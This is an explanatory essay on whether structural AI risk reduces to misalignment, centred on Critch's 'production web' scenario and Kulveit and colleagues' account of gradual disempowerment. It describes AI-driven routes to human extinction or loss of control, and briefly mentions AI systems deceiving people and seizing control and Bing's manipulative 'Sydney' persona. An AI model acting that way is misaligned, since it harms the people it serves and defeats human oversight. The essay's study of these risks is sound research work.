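# Whether structural AI risk reduces to misalignment or principal-agent failure

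## What structural risk, misalignment and reduction mean

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm that arises from the incentives and relations among people, organisations and AI systems, and not mainly from a fault in one system or the intent of one person. An arms race is a familiar model, because each side may want peace and still have reason to build weapons. Some researchers in AI safety and AI governance think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in this way alone. Others reply that any such catastrophe, when described in detail, turns out to involve an AI system that was not doing what its owner wanted, or a person who was careless, malicious or seeking power.

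Much of the argument has been about a story the AI researcher Andrew Critch told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, companies buy software that can manage their staff. Companies that hold back fall behind, so nearly every company automates. The automated companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and they sell people many cheap goods. Their boards can no longer tell whose interests the companies serve. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen dwindle until humans die out.

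The story does not specify whether every company's AI obeys its board. Even if every one did, all of the systems may have been misaligned, because no board asked for a planet without oxygen. The boards kept giving orders after they had begun to worry, so they may have been at fault. But a board that told its company to slow down would only have lost its customers to a rival, and the oxygen would still have run out.

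### Accident, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI*, by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), drew the distinction between misuse, accident and structural risk that later writers start from. They define misuse as harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and on a single agent whose different conduct would have made it much less likely. A risk is structural when changing one agent's conduct would leave the danger roughly the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may explain more than the event that set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European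 railways of 1914. The trains ran as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to start and widen a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

AI can change the situation in which people act, and existing pressures can affect how people build AI. As an example of the first, better data analysis might let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its power to retaliate, would then have reason to strike early in a crisis even if its leaders wanted only to defend themselves. This could happen without any AI system taking part in the fighting. As an example of the second, an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018 although it had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent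 the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

It is hard to describe the Uber crash as simply an accident or as misuse. In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objects to the pair of terms for this reason. He says almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Krueger calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, "like climate change", and also expects the people who deploy AI to behave recklessly and negligently. On this usage, a risk can be structural even when many of the people involved are culpable.

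Culpability is a matter of degree. A comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which treats structure more as a way of looking at risks than as a class of them, borrows a scale from law. The scale starts with intent, followed by knowing that harm would result as a side effect, recklessness (knowing there was a chance of harm), negligence (not knowing but being expected to) and accident (not knowing and not being expected to). The boards in Critch's story move along this scale. A board that bought management software in the first year could hardly have foreseen the end, but one that renewed the contract when oxygen levels were already falling knew what it was helping to do. If that board's refusal would have saved no one, whether it was negligent depends on what care one can reasonably expect from an actor who cannot change the result alone.

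*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, gives a newer definition that refers to alignment. A harm is structural if it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. This test considers changing only one person or system at a time. Suppose that twenty companies each run a badly misaligned system, and that any nineteen of these systems are enough to exhaust the water supply. The harm is structural by this test because fixing one system would not prevent it, yet fixing all twenty would. A harm can therefore be structural under this definition and still result entirely from misalignment.

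### Alignment, principals and agents

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, defined alignment in the narrow sense on which much of the dispute depends. He calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This property is usually called intent alignment. It depends on the system's motives, not on its knowledge or skill. A system that buys apples because it believes its operator likes apples is aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system may also overlook a harmful side effect, or try to build an aligned successor and produce a misaligned one.

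A stricter standard of alignment requires success as well as effort. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calls it impact alignment. The automated companies' systems might try hard to serve the boards and still help to ruin the air, because none of them could predict what the other companies' systems would do. They would then be intent-aligned but not impact-aligned, so whether they count as aligned depends on the standard used.

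Intent alignment holds between an AI system and a particular party, and there may be more than one party. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe people as delegating tasks to AI systems, and they classify delegation by the number of human parties and then the number of systems. In single-single delegation, one human party delegates to one system. In multi-multi delegation, many parties delegate to many systems. Single-single alignment is intent alignment within one such pair. The human party can be a company or a ministry if it is united enough for the system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition, and a board split into two factions might not. They also expect one-to-one delegation to be short-lived wherever a system is powerful, because outsiders will want a share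 of the control, its makers can earn money by selling copies, and rival laboratories will reproduce its capabilities.

Economists call the party who delegates a task the principal and the party who carries it out the agent, which may be a person, a firm or an AI system. A principal-agent failure occurs when the agent serves some other end and the principal cannot fully see this or cannot replace the agent. Misaligned AI is one instance, but shareholders and boards, boards and executives, and citizens and governments are also principals and agents. An AI system could be perfectly aligned with an executive who is cheating the shareholders. There would then be single-single alignment between the AI system and the executive, but a principal-agent failure between the executive and the shareholders. A critic of structural risk can therefore attribute the fault either to the AI system or to the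 people it obeys.

### Three claims that "reduces to" can make

The first claim, about possibility, is that no structural catastrophe can occur without a misaligned system or a culpable principal. A single coherent counterexample, however unlikely, would refute it. The second, about sufficiency, is that solving alignment would prevent nearly all structural catastrophes. This is a forecast, so a few exceptions would not refute it. The third, about priority, is that alignment work is the best way to reduce structural risk. This depends on where the next researcher or dollar would do the most good.

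The sufficiency claim can hold while the possibility claim fails. In one version of the nuclear case, every government has a loyal and honest AI adviser. In ninety-nine crises out of a hundred, the advisers see the war coming and the leaders step back. In the hundredth, two governments that want only to defend themselves each know that the other could destroy their missiles. Neither can prove that it won't strike first, and one of them strikes, even though the leaders took every care that a reasonable person would take. That war refutes the possibility claim, but the sufficiency claim can still hold because alignment prevented the other ninety-nine.

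The possibility claim also does not imply the sufficiency claim, because it allows for cases where people are culpable and their machines obey them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI agents with general abilities, would leave a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. If reckless or power-hungry principals were responsible for every structural catastrophe, the possibility claim would be true, but solving alignment might prevent few of those catastrophes.

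The priority claim does not follow from the other two claims. Suppose that every structural catastrophe involves a misaligned system, and that solving alignment would prevent them all. Suppose also that companies cannot sell software that works against their customers, and so solve alignment themselves, in time and at their own expense. One more publicly funded alignment researcher would then add almost nothing, while a diplomat who secured an inspection treaty as a safeguard against delay might add a good deal. Critch reasoned similarly about research on keeping AI reliable when conditions change. He gave that field one out of ten for its help to existential safety, which he defined as the prevention of AI risks at least comparable to human extinction, and noted that companies already have strong commercial incentives to make progress in it. He gave accountability in machine learning eight.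 He called the scores "entirely subjective". The priority claim could also be true if the other two were false. Solving alignment might prevent only a third of these catastrophes and still be the best investment if nobody knew how to obtain the agreements that would prevent the rest.

Most of the published disagreement is about whether alignment is sufficient to prevent structural risk. Critch and Krueger described both views in 2020. An optimist expects people with powerful, obedient AI to coordinate through ordinary politics, as governments did when they signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-damaging chemicals in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist points to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from interactions between competing traders' algorithms. Critch and Krueger declined to predict which precedent would apply and argued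 for preparing in advance. The main difference between the two cases is speed, and fourteen years is a long time to take to respond when AI is making the decisions.

Critch, Krueger, and Jan Kulveit and his colleagues are the main writers who deny that single-single alignment would be enough. Their main opponents are Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both replied to Critch's story in 2021. The debate continues, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts, including Kulveit's, of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

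### Four outcomes

These writers do not always have the same catastrophe in mind. The clearest is human extinction, which Critch and Krueger use as their threshold, partly because people can agree on the survival of the species more easily than on what would benefit humanity.

Another outcome is that all humans lose power, including owners and officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) distinguish two economic forms of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth, and may grow richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks to almost nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities, even though the economy looks prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of power could plausibly end in extinction, but relative disempowerment alone would leave billions of people alive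 and comfortable.

If most humans lose power but not all, a few people keep control, and their machines may serve them faithfully. Descriptions of gradual change do not always distinguish this from everyone losing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, and traces one route to it in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to live. On that route, the owners of the machines could still support themselves and stay in power. All humans would lose power only if something else removed the owners from control.

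The widest category is a future much worse than it could have been. In 2021, Christiano told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that he thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance that alignment succeeds. He also named a danger outside alignment: as AI changes how people talk and think about what they want, a society could settle on values that its earlier members would have rejected, with nobody outside it to notice the mistake.

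The sufficiency claim can be true of one of these outcomes and false of another. AI that obeys its owners may well prevent extinction, since the owners want to live, but its obedience does not stop them from ruling everyone else and may make that easier.

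## The case that loyal AI systems can jointly bring about a catastrophe

People who want to live and whose AI systems obey them could still die out if the danger comes from a process that none of them controls. Critch argues this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls a process robust and agent-agnostic if it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the distracted walker tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because people change places on the way, and whoever is in front tends to choose the route while whoever is behind tends to follow.

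Critch points out that if you want to keep one friend on the walk away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group into going elsewhere than to talk your friend into leaving the group. Similarly, he thinks that for some routes to human extinction, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies deal with each other. He also thinks some processes of this kind can be good, and endorses a proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he sees as one that would protect society.

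### How the production web forms

Critch calls the group of automated companies in his story the "production web." The story supports his view best if every company's software does what its board asks, and most of the steps are easy to imagine that way.

The management software analyzes a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can hand over nearly all their work to it, including settling quarrels among staff. Firms that allow this respond faster and close more deals, so other firms have to allow it too. One company then builds an engineering version of the software that can improve the management version. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

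Automated companies can trade most quickly with each other, so firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to do so, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. In time the group can run without any input from outside. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, compares this self-contained production to an algal bloom, which feeds on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons swimmers as a side effect. Once the group is self-sufficient, its companies no longer need money or labour from people, so they have no commercial reason to please them.

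The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace payments and regulators fall behind. Lawsuits are little help, because antitrust policy is based mainly on whether consumers are worse off, and the goods are cheap. By the time people agree on the danger, the factories are well defended, and they keep using up the water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

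This last step is the hardest to reconcile with loyal software. Critch does not describe the decision that leads an obedient system to use up the air its own directors breathe. He also describes the companies' true objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters tuned for productive business, and critics reply that such companies are simply misaligned. The story works with loyal systems only if each company's share of the damage is too small to persuade its directors to give up the profit, and a company that held back would lose its business to a rival that did not.

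Critch and Russell changed two details when they retold the story. In the 2021 version, each company was roughly "maximizing production" in its sector. In the retelling, the software has learned to pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders, so the companies have more or less the same goals as companies today. The ending is also less certain. At best, people agree to shut the web down and live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight the companies or die out before they can organise a defence.

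*TASRA* also has a smaller story in which the software gives all of its users what they ask for. Employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested within a year, and turn away people with bad scores. Some of those people cannot find work and steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, and because unemployment predicts theft, they investigate and arrest more unemployed people. Reports of the arrests become part of the algorithm's data, and it then gives those people even worse scores. No employer or police force set out to create this cycle, and none could end it alone by giving up the software. The harm is far short of a catastrophe, but the story is easier to believe than the production web because it needs only a few ordinary decisions.

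### Three versions with the same ending

Critch gives three versions of the production web story. In 1a, the version above, managers are the first to automate their jobs. In 1b, engineers are the first. Coding assistants spread through the economy, some companies use them to build negotiating software, and one company later develops an automated manager.

Version 1c starts with managers again, but banks and governments respond better. Some banks automate and keep up with the flow of payments. Governments demand regular reports on the companies' spending, how it serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments can't find a way to do it without a civil war against the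 companies and everyone who depends on them.

All three versions end with human extinction. This matters to Critch because events move in the same direction even though their order and the parts people play have changed. He offers two explanations of the ending. In one, many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being mainly responsible. In the other, the pressure to compete in production gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. Critch considers the explanations compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, but they suggest different remedies. The first suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The second suggests reducing competition to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable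 and arguably necessary.

The matching endings are weak evidence about real economies, since one person wrote all three. Versions 1a and 1b differ mainly in which jobs are automated first, and few people would expect that to decide whether humanity survives. Version 1c is more informative because its institutions do much of what a sensible reader would recommend. They fail because countries compete for companies much as companies compete for customers. A reader who expects the major governments to agree on common rules has no reason to accept that ending.

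Critch also wrote a much faster version, 1d, in which self-running organisations bargain over the internet and have deals with almost every major company by day 150. They give homeowners cars and yachts to prevent regulation, and send armed drones to some heads of state to encourage them to give up their nuclear weapons. Loyal software seems unlikely to do this, so 1d adds little to the case.

### Competitive pressure as a control loop

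Critch thinks that a process this robust probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In the production web, the mechanism is competitive pressure. A company whose board slows down loses customers, and a bank that cannot keep up loses business to one that can. Nobody has to intend these corrections, and Critch warns against treating the pressure as an agent with its own aims. He thinks the idea is useful because it allows predictions without much detail. For example, one could predict that machines will take over managing money without knowing whether existing banks will automate or new firms will replace them.

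If the loop is strong and a company's board refuses to buy more farmland, the company shrinks and its competitors buy the land, even if its software is perfectly loyal. Loyal software could add to the pressure, because a company that can trust its software completely has less reason to slow down and check the software's work, and its rivals then have to match its speed.

The strength of the loop is uncertain. A dominant company can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes refuse to deal with machines. Critch acknowledges that companies have raced to the top or the middle on safety as well as to the bottom, and that the pattern probably varies by industry. He also says someone still needs to work out how much pressure would be tolerable.

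Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. It is good evidence that an industry can keep going long after many people have concluded that it does serious harm. It is weaker evidence that this can happen when nobody is at fault, because Critch and Russell attribute the difficulty to oil companies' deliberate interference with regulators.

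### A game with ten firms

A small game shows how loyal systems and sensible owners can produce a result that none of them wants. Ten firms each have an AI system that does exactly what its owners want. Each firm can cut the time its staff spend overseeing the system. A cut speeds up the firm's work, which raises its payoff by 3. But the faster systems wear down something that all ten firms depend on, so each cut also lowers every firm's payoff by 1, including that of the firm that made it. A firm is therefore 2 better off if it cuts, whatever the others do.

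| Other firms that cut | Result for a firm that keeps its oversight | Result for a firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

All ten firms cut, and each ends at minus 7. If they had all held back, each would have ended at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Critch and Russell warn that AI systems serving different people could end up in one. Honest advice would not be enough to get the firms out. A faithful AI system would tell its owners that every firm was heading for minus 7, that every firm would get 0 if all of them held back, and that its owners would get minus 9 if they alone held back. It would still recommend the cut unless it could find a way to change what the other firms did.

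The game is a small counterexample to the possibility claim, which holds that a structural catastrophe always involves a misaligned system or a culpable principal. The counterexample succeeds only if a board is blameless when it makes a cut that all its rivals are also making. Some people would blame the board, since each cut raises its own firm's payoff by 2 and lowers the other nine firms' combined payoff by 9.

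The loss of 7 in the game could represent a bad year rather than a catastrophe, and raising the stakes also affects what the firms will do. Suppose that all the cuts together would cause human extinction, which each board counts as a loss of 1,000, and that each cut adds an equal share of that loss. With ten firms, a firm that cuts gains 3 but adds 100 to its own loss, so no firm cuts. With a thousand firms, it adds only 1 to its own loss, so they all cut and everyone dies. On these numbers, cutting is the best choice only if there are more than 333 firms.

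A catastrophe of this kind therefore needs many small contributions, or boards that wrongly believe their contributions are small. This condition fits the production web, which includes almost every company, better than it fits a race between two governments or a few AI laboratories. In a small race, the prize for winning would have to be worth far more than 3.

The game also does not settle whether the firms could agree not to cut. A fine of more than 2 for each cut would be enough to deter them. They might not need a regulator if they played the game repeatedly and could see each other's cuts. Each firm could threaten to cut in every later round if anyone else cut once. A firm that broke the agreement would then gain 2 in that round and lose 7 in each round afterwards, so it would do better to keep the agreement as long as it valued each round at more than two-ninths as much as the one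 before. These conditions are missing in Critch's story, where auditors cannot see what the companies are doing, and there may be no later rounds in which to punish anyone by the time the damage is obvious.

A partial agreement would also help, up to a point. If four firms held back while the other six cut, the four would each get minus 6, which is better than minus 7. But the six would do better still, at minus 3 each. If customers and investors then moved to the firms with the best results, the four would shrink, and over time fewer firms would hold back. The game doesn't include this kind of selection, but Critch's control loop depends on it.

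### Bargaining failure and Critch's estimates

When critics replied in 2021 that the companies in his story were misaligned, Critch said he had meant to describe a bargaining failure, in which everyone takes part in a system they all think is bad because they have failed to agree on a better one. Each board wishes the others would slow down, but they have no agreement to do so, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is part of the reason. He expected companies to work hard at making their systems reliable, but only until the systems were good enough to protect the companies' competitive positions. Human survival might require a higher standard, which no company would have a commercial reason to meet alone.

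In the same exchange he put the chance of a race to the bottom that ends in human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more. In this scenario two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until people die out without having chosen to. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. He said both figures had fallen significantly over roughly three years because computer scientists were discussing bad outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. These are personal judgements, not the output of a model. The 10 per cent also covers people losing control of their machines, so it is not an estimate of the risk from loyal machines alone.

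Critch has since restated his view with much higher probabilities. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general abilities and die out as a result. He added another 50 per cent for "industrial dehumanization", in which people keep control at first and then gradually give it up to an economy that does not need them. He cited the production web as an earlier account of this process. That left a 15 per cent chance of survival. He expected the process to be most likely between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. His categories differ slightly from those of 2021, but in both years he considered the gradual route more likely.

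The 2024 figures seem to be Critch's latest published estimates. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes another unintended extinction but gives no probabilities. In it, robots win legal rights and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters, and solar panels replace farms until most people starve. Many of the robots have no owners by then, so the story is not about loyal systems. Critch returned to the risks of conflict in March 2026 in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, but gave no new figures.

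His explanation of the gradual route had also changed by 2024. In his 2021 account, every board wanted to slow down but could not get the others to agree. In 2024 he expected between 1 and 10 per cent of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, and to gain power as this happened, until they died too. Some of them would want it to happen, while others would care more about their own goals. After talking with hundreds of colleagues in the field, he judged that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, were comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals.

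Solving alignment would not stop these people, so the newer argument counts against the sufficiency claim. It does not affect the possibility claim, because the people it describes are culpable. The 2021 story is still the one to use for that claim.

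## The case that institutions can stop serving people once AI replaces labour

The governments in Critch's production web fail to restrain the companies because countries compete for business. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments might also fail because a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. They make the same argument about the economy and culture. In their view, all three have served people fairly well, partly because none could run without people.

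People keep these systems working in their favour deliberately, when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought. An employer who cares nothing for the staff still has to keep them fit to work. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. It also limits how bad things can get. States have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but they still depended on people, and the states that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI did the work, that limit might disappear.

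Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for institutions as well as machines. An economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and it can gradually stop doing so even while every AI system in it does its assigned task. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, which contradicts the sufficiency claim.

### The economy

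Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the United States' output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People therefore provide most of the work and most of the demand. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as an example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas supply it mainly out of self-interest, and customers can afford it mainly because they do work that others will pay for.

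Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. An AI system could do both, so the people it replaced might have no better job to move into. Firms would have strong reasons to replace them, because a trained system can be copied for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Firms also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages when they employ people, but nothing comparable when they use software. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which makes the replacement more likely.

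The paper includes a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over all remaining tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the tasks that machines can't do, and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that watched only average pay might think the change was going well until shortly before the collapse.

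People lose influence over the economy when they can no longer earn a living by working. Strikers cannot pressure an employer who can replace them with software, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters have little to spend. Firms and households may also let AI systems choose their investments and suppliers, so human preferences would guide less of the remaining spending.

This argument is stronger for workers than for owners of capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that wages will end but expects owners to keep earning income from their capital, which would concentrate economic power in a few people without taking it from everyone. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. That is evidence that owners can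 fall behind when the economy changes quickly, although the entrepreneurs who overtook them were also human.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, values and practices as well as art and media. They treat these as competing to spread, much as organisms do. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, as recipes and money do, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But a practice that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others, which limited how much harm a practice could do and still survive.

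AI systems could write stories, pass them on and choose which ones people see. An ideology ruinous for people could then survive without healthy human communities to support it. At that point people would have lost their influence over culture, even if they still produced a great deal of art. The paper compares this outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

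The speed of change is a separate danger. Societies took decades to learn to handle spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. Even if AI systems were optimising only for people's attention, they could test new forms of persuasion much faster than people could learn to resist them.

The paper's most direct evidence is a chatbot persona. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile and occasionally manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and companies trained later models on these texts. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, will behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that behaviour can pass from one AI system to another through public writing. But people spread Sydney because they found it interesting, and companies now usually adjust their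 products to keep similar characters from appearing.

Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people who still had most of the money. He expects that they would choose what to watch and read, and that when people's choices harmed them, others would notice and copy someone else. Kulveit replied that this takes people's preferences as given, when culture does much to form them. His example was anonymous accounts in right-wing American discussions on Twitter. Some of their owners live in India or Pakistan and have almost no economic power, yet he thinks they influence the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and that ideas that harmed Musk had generally reduced his influence.

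The example does show that wealth is a poor defence against other people's ideas. It gives less support to the claim that culture could drift in a direction nobody wanted, because the account holders want the money they earn from their posts.

### The state

Of the arguments Kulveit and colleagues make, the one about states has the most historical evidence. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them for taxes, labour and military service. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

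Rentier states are the paper's main example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. These states rely largely on outside income, such as oil revenue, and collect little tax from their people. Citizens who pay no tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the leading families loyal. If AI companies produced most of a country's wealth, taxes on them could have the same effect as oil revenue.

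AI could also remove a check that rentier states still face. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside during a coup, and who have relatives among the people they are told to control. Automated forces would have no such family ties, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it started. If AI systems drafted and interpreted legislation, laws could also become so complicated that citizens needed other AI systems to tell them their rights.

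Citizens could keep voting but still lose their influence once the government can raise money, keep order and administer the country without their cooperation, because it can then ignore them with little consequence. Kulveit and colleagues expect this change to be hard to notice because the government might still provide good services and keep crime low.

The evidence from oil states has two limitations. First, a government's source of income does not settle how it treats its people. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may survive oil money if they exist before it arrives. Second, every rentier state has human rulers, who are often very powerful. The comparison supports a forecast that most citizens will lose power, but it offers no example of a state whose rulers have also lost control of it.

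### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can do harm as well as help the systems correct each other. States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but tobacco companies also used their profits for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. If AI made some companies much richer and left people with less to spend, those companies could campaign for laws and ideas that favoured further automation.

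These connections could also help people. A government that still answered to voters could tax and regulate the companies. The paper therefore needs a reason to expect the harmful influence to outweigh the helpful influence, and it gives two.

Using one system to repair another puts more strain on the one that is still working. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can buy what they need again, but they now depend on the government for their living, and the government no longer depends on them for taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative media gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control would keep the government in check, but would also make it more vulnerable if the voters had been manipulated.

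Davidson suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that they don't depend permanently on state payments. Kulveit objects that owners also depend on the state, because it enforces their property rights. This is already true today, but someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them may be less able to recover than someone who can work. Davidson's plan would therefore reduce the danger but not remove it.

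The second reason is that similar pressures affect all three systems at once. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits. States compete in AI because they want wealth and military strength. Some people with AI partners try to reduce the stigma around these relationships. None of them intends to take power away from humanity, and they don't need to cooperate for that to happen.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that no AI system has to seek power. In their account, people hand over one decision after another, each time because the machine is cheaper, faster or better company, and the AI systems need not have a plan or even act as agents. In the more familiar account of an AI takeover, systems with their own goals deceive people and then seize control. Davidson agrees that researchers have paid too little attention to the gradual loss of control, although he thinks the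 convincing versions still need AI that is more mildly misaligned.

The paper's proposed remedies face the same pressures. They include compulsory human oversight of important decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. Each gives up some economic value, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopts strict rules alone may also fall behind, as the stricter countries do in Critch's story. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. They also suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests as fast as other AI systems operate, and research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems serving human ends. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan.

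### Formal power and real power

Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose their influence over the state, but he expects the people who formally control it to keep theirs. A president who can give orders to an obedient system seems to have more power than one who has to persuade a civil service.

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit questioned this with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax office, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the thirteenth century. At first the monarch had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money. Today the office collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Kulveit thinks AI-run institutions could similarly collect income in people's names while those people had little control over it.

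He applies this to leaders too, arguing that the person nominally in charge of a large state or company often serves the institution more than they direct it. He expects governments to align their AI systems with the state as a whole, which would leave officials approving whatever the systems propose. The alternative, aligning the systems with one person such as the president, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight it. Davidson asked why officials would not foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. He also asked why a system loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

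Another commenter in the same discussion objected that the British monarchy did not lose its power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II defied Parliament again and lost the throne to a king who accepted less power. The American colonies then broke away in a war over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs had good reason to give up the rest of their power peacefully. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be machines overthrowing some governments by force and the others surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

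The objection is good, but it doesn't refute all of Kulveit's point. An office can keep its title and formal rights for centuries after someone else starts making the decisions. The British case doesn't show that decision-making can move without force or the threat of it. It also doesn't show that humans can lose power altogether, because the decisions moved to Parliament, which is made up of people.

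The critic thought persuasion was a better comparison. Most of the best eighteenth-century writers were not great aristocrats, and some kings and nobles came to accept their arguments for wider political rights. AI systems that produced most of what people read could similarly persuade them to give power to AI. But the French court read Voltaire because no writer who supported the aristocracy was as witty. If AI made good writing cheap, a group with 1 per cent of the funding might produce work as engaging as everyone else's, and people could choose the side they preferred.

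### The demand for a story in which nobody keeps power

When the paper appeared, an early commenter asked for a simple story, exaggerated if necessary, in which every step was plausible and no human had power at the end. The story had to end with AI systems settling the stars in pursuit of values that no person holds, while the last people starve. It also had to explain how the shareholders had lost their money, and why no politician could win an election by pointing out that the country was building gold statues to AI gods while its people went hungry. Without such a story, the commenter thought the evidence pointed to a few people taking control.

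Davidson made a similar complaint. A few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, truthful, superhuman AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose everything. He could not see why so few people would then keep competing instead of reaching an agreement.

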